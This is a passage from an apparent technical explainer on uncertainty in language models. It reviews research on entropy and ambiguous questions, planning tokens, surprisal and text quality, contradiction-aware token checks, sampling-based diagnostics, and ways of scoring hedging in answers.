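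Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same weakness in six uncertainty measures. One of their example questions is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. The answer could be "dyslexia" or "anagram", and a model that knows both may look as uncertain as one that knows neither.

They also tested whether uncertainty measures could identify the ambiguous questions. With Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, a dataset of such questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Classifiers using the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. When the researchers gave their error predictors information about ambiguity, some measures improved by more than 10 points on a scale that compares the benefit of rejecting uncertain answers with the benefit of rejecting only the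 wrong ones.

### How much high entropy is about phrasing

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning* that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens in reasoning texts belonged to phrases that guide the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach". The term "forking tokens" may therefore be misleading, because it suggests that high-entropy positions are choices between lines of argument.

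They identified the phrases automatically, on the assumption that planning language recurs across many solutions:

1. Extract every sequence of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions.
2. Convert the sequences to embeddings and cluster those with similar meanings.
3. Count how many solutions contain at least one sequence from each cluster, and keep the top 20% of clusters.

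A planning token is any token in one of the remaining phrases, which introduce a deduction, open a new branch or go back to an earlier point. All other tokens, including those used for calculations and formatting, are execution tokens. The researchers counted a token as high-entropy if its entropy was in the top 30%.

More than half of the planning tokens were high-entropy. Together with the 10% figure, this implies that planning tokens made up less than 6% of the text. Even if all of them had been high-entropy, they would have made up less than 20% of the high-entropy group, so the 10% figure is low partly because planning tokens were rare. They were still at least 1.7 times as likely as an average token to be high-entropy, so entropy contains some information about planning.

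The figure also depends on the list of phrases. Wang and colleagues describe the list as precise but not exhaustive, and any planning phrase it misses counts as execution. A single word such as "however" can redirect an argument, but it counts as planning only within a longer phrase on the list. Removing 30% of the phrases at random left the training curves looking much the same, but this doesn't test the 10% figure. The researchers conclude from a highlighted example that most high-entropy tokens reflect variation in phrasing. That is plausible, but they did not measure how many of the other 90% could change without affecting the argument.

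A training experiment gives more direct evidence that extra entropy isn't necessarily useful. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, with and without a bonus for high entropy at every token. The bonus raised token entropy and made answers longer, but reduced accuracy on five of six mathematics benchmarks. On Math500, accuracy was 57.4% with the bonus and 77.6% without it.

### Information content and text quality

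Noncommittal answers are often bland, and research on text quality links blandness with too little entropy rather than too much. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that text seems human-like when its total surprisal is close to the model's entropy over whole texts. They reasoned that text with very high surprisal is hard to process and text with very low surprisal is boring.

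They tested the idea on news summaries and on stories by a fine-tuned GPT-2. For each task and decoding method, five people rated each of 200 texts, and the researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 random samples. The surprisals of human-written stories and the best-rated generated ones clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated stories tended to have much lower surprisal. Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy also had higher average ratings than the rest.

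These results are better evidence that very predictable text is bad than that very surprising text is bad, since the worst stories were mostly at the predictable end. They also don't show that a surprisal close to the entropy is enough to make a text good. Random samples from a model have that property on average by definition, but people often find them incoherent.

In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2023), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues applied the idea to single words. In human text from three tasks, the difference between a token's surprisal and the entropy at its position averaged about zero. They took this as evidence that people choose words with close to the expected amount of information. But the average would be zero for any text that follows the model's distribution. Both quantities are also near zero wherever the next word is obvious, which would produce many small differences whatever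 people prefer.

They then built a truncation rule that keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy, adding tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. In the earlier four-token example, the token with probability 0.25 has the surprisal closest to the entropy. With a threshold of 0.2, one of the settings they tested, the rule would keep only that token and remove the most probable one.

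Human ratings did not show a clear benefit from the new rule. On a scale from 1 to 5, stories from GPT-2 large averaged between 4.09 and 4.15 under all nine sampling settings, with a standard error of 0.02. The new rule scored 4.15 and 4.13, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 scored 4.13, and human-written stories scored 4.12. The theory may still explain why extremely predictable text reads badly, but choosing tokens whose surprisal was closer to the entropy made little difference to the ratings of stories that people already rated highly.

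### Checks that tell the causes apart

The quickest way to tell why a distribution is flat is to read the leading candidates. "Big" and "large" suggest a choice of wording, while "1871" and "1874" suggest a choice of fact. The kind of token also helps identify the cause. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026), which studies how models turn written instructions into settings for network equipment, measures entropy separately for values and keywords. High entropy on a value suggests that the instruction left it out, while high entropy on a keyword suggests uncertainty about the task or the syntax.

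In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) automate the comparison of candidate tokens. In one of their examples, a model is writing a price, and its candidates after "$1," include "699" and "499", which contradict each other. Its candidates after "$1,699 with" include "an" and "the", which do not.

Their method looks up which tokens most often appear next to each candidate on Wikipedia. Candidates that share many neighbours can replace each other in a sentence, so the method treats them as contradictory unless one is the beginning of the other. It then combines these comparisons with the candidates' probabilities in a matrix and calculates the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. The result equals the candidates' ordinary entropy if they all fully contradict each other, and is lower otherwise.

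The researchers tested the method on 9,359 claims in four languages, written by 16 models and checked by people. They compared methods on the claims each ranked as most suspicious, up to the point where it had found 20% of the false ones. In this range, an average of 78% of the claims flagged by the new method were false, compared with 69% for CCP, the best earlier method. The new method added 5.6% to generation time, while CCP added 46% for similar overall accuracy.

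Comparing meanings contributed only part of this performance. Across the full range of claims, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a method finds more false claims with fewer false alarms, was 0.476 for the full method and 0.452 for the candidates' entropy alone. The method also requires token probabilities, and it doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from a question with several right answers. For example, "granite" and "basalt" count as contradictory candidates, though each is right for a different part of the crust.

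A more thorough check is to continue the text from each leading candidate several times and group the final answers by meaning. The effect of the choice is then

entropy of all the answers − average entropy of the answers after each candidate

with every candidate weighted by its probability. If two equally likely candidates always lead to the same answer, the result is 0. If each always leads to a different answer, it is 0.693 nats.

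Sampling also helps decide whether to trust an answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, found that repetition among sampled answers was a better guide than the probability the model assigned to an answer, especially on ambiguous questions. This is compatible with the poor results that Tomov and colleagues report, because a method can beat the alternatives and still perform badly.

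The most direct way to test whether missing information is the cause is to supply it and measure again. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini questions about 400 passages, ten times each, with different amounts of the passage in the prompt. He calculated the fraction of entropy removed as (H₀ − H) / H₀, where H is the entropy of the answers with the passage and H₀ is the entropy without it. On average, the full passage removed about 80% of the entropy. For example, when asked about the theme of Super Bowl 50, the model gave various answers without the passage but always answered "Golden anniversary" with it.

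Clarifying the question and supplying a fact test for different causes of disagreement between answers. If specifying "continental crust" makes the answers agree on granite, the question was ambiguous. If they still differ, supplying a passage about continental rocks can show whether the model lacked the knowledge.

This check misses errors where entropy is already zero without the passage. For 41 of the 400 questions, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. When asked what AFC stands for, for example, it answered "Asian Football Confederation" instead of "American Football Conference". Van Buuren calls this bias, but the question is ambiguous without the passage because both expansions are real. The model gave one meaning without mentioning the other.

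### Scoring hedging in the text

None of these checks measures whether an answer commits to a position, which requires looking at the text itself. The simplest method is to count hedging words. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) counts words such as "might" and "perhaps" and phrases such as "I think", then divides the total by the length of the text. The paper notes that this can overcount hedges, because "may" can express permission and "could" can express ability.

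Another option is to use a language model as a judge. The judge in *Clash of Languages* (2026) rates hedging from 1, for a direct argument without caveats, to 5, for a response with so many caveats that its position is hard to find. *It Depends* (2025) instead sorts responses to ambiguous questions into answers that commit to one reading, hedges, and requests for clarification, so a useful question to the user does not count as evasion.

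A single rating for a long answer may hide that it states some claims firmly and others doubtfully. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits each response into claims, has a judge rate how decisively the response states each one, and compares the rating with how well the claim agrees with other sampled responses. The response presents a guess as fact when it decisively states a claim that other samples contradict, and is too cautious when it hedges a claim that they all support.

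A high hedging score doesn't always indicate a poor answer. If the prompt doesn't give the borrower's income or plans, "It depends on your situation" may be the best short answer to the mortgage question. Asking again with those details would show whether the model will recommend a rate.
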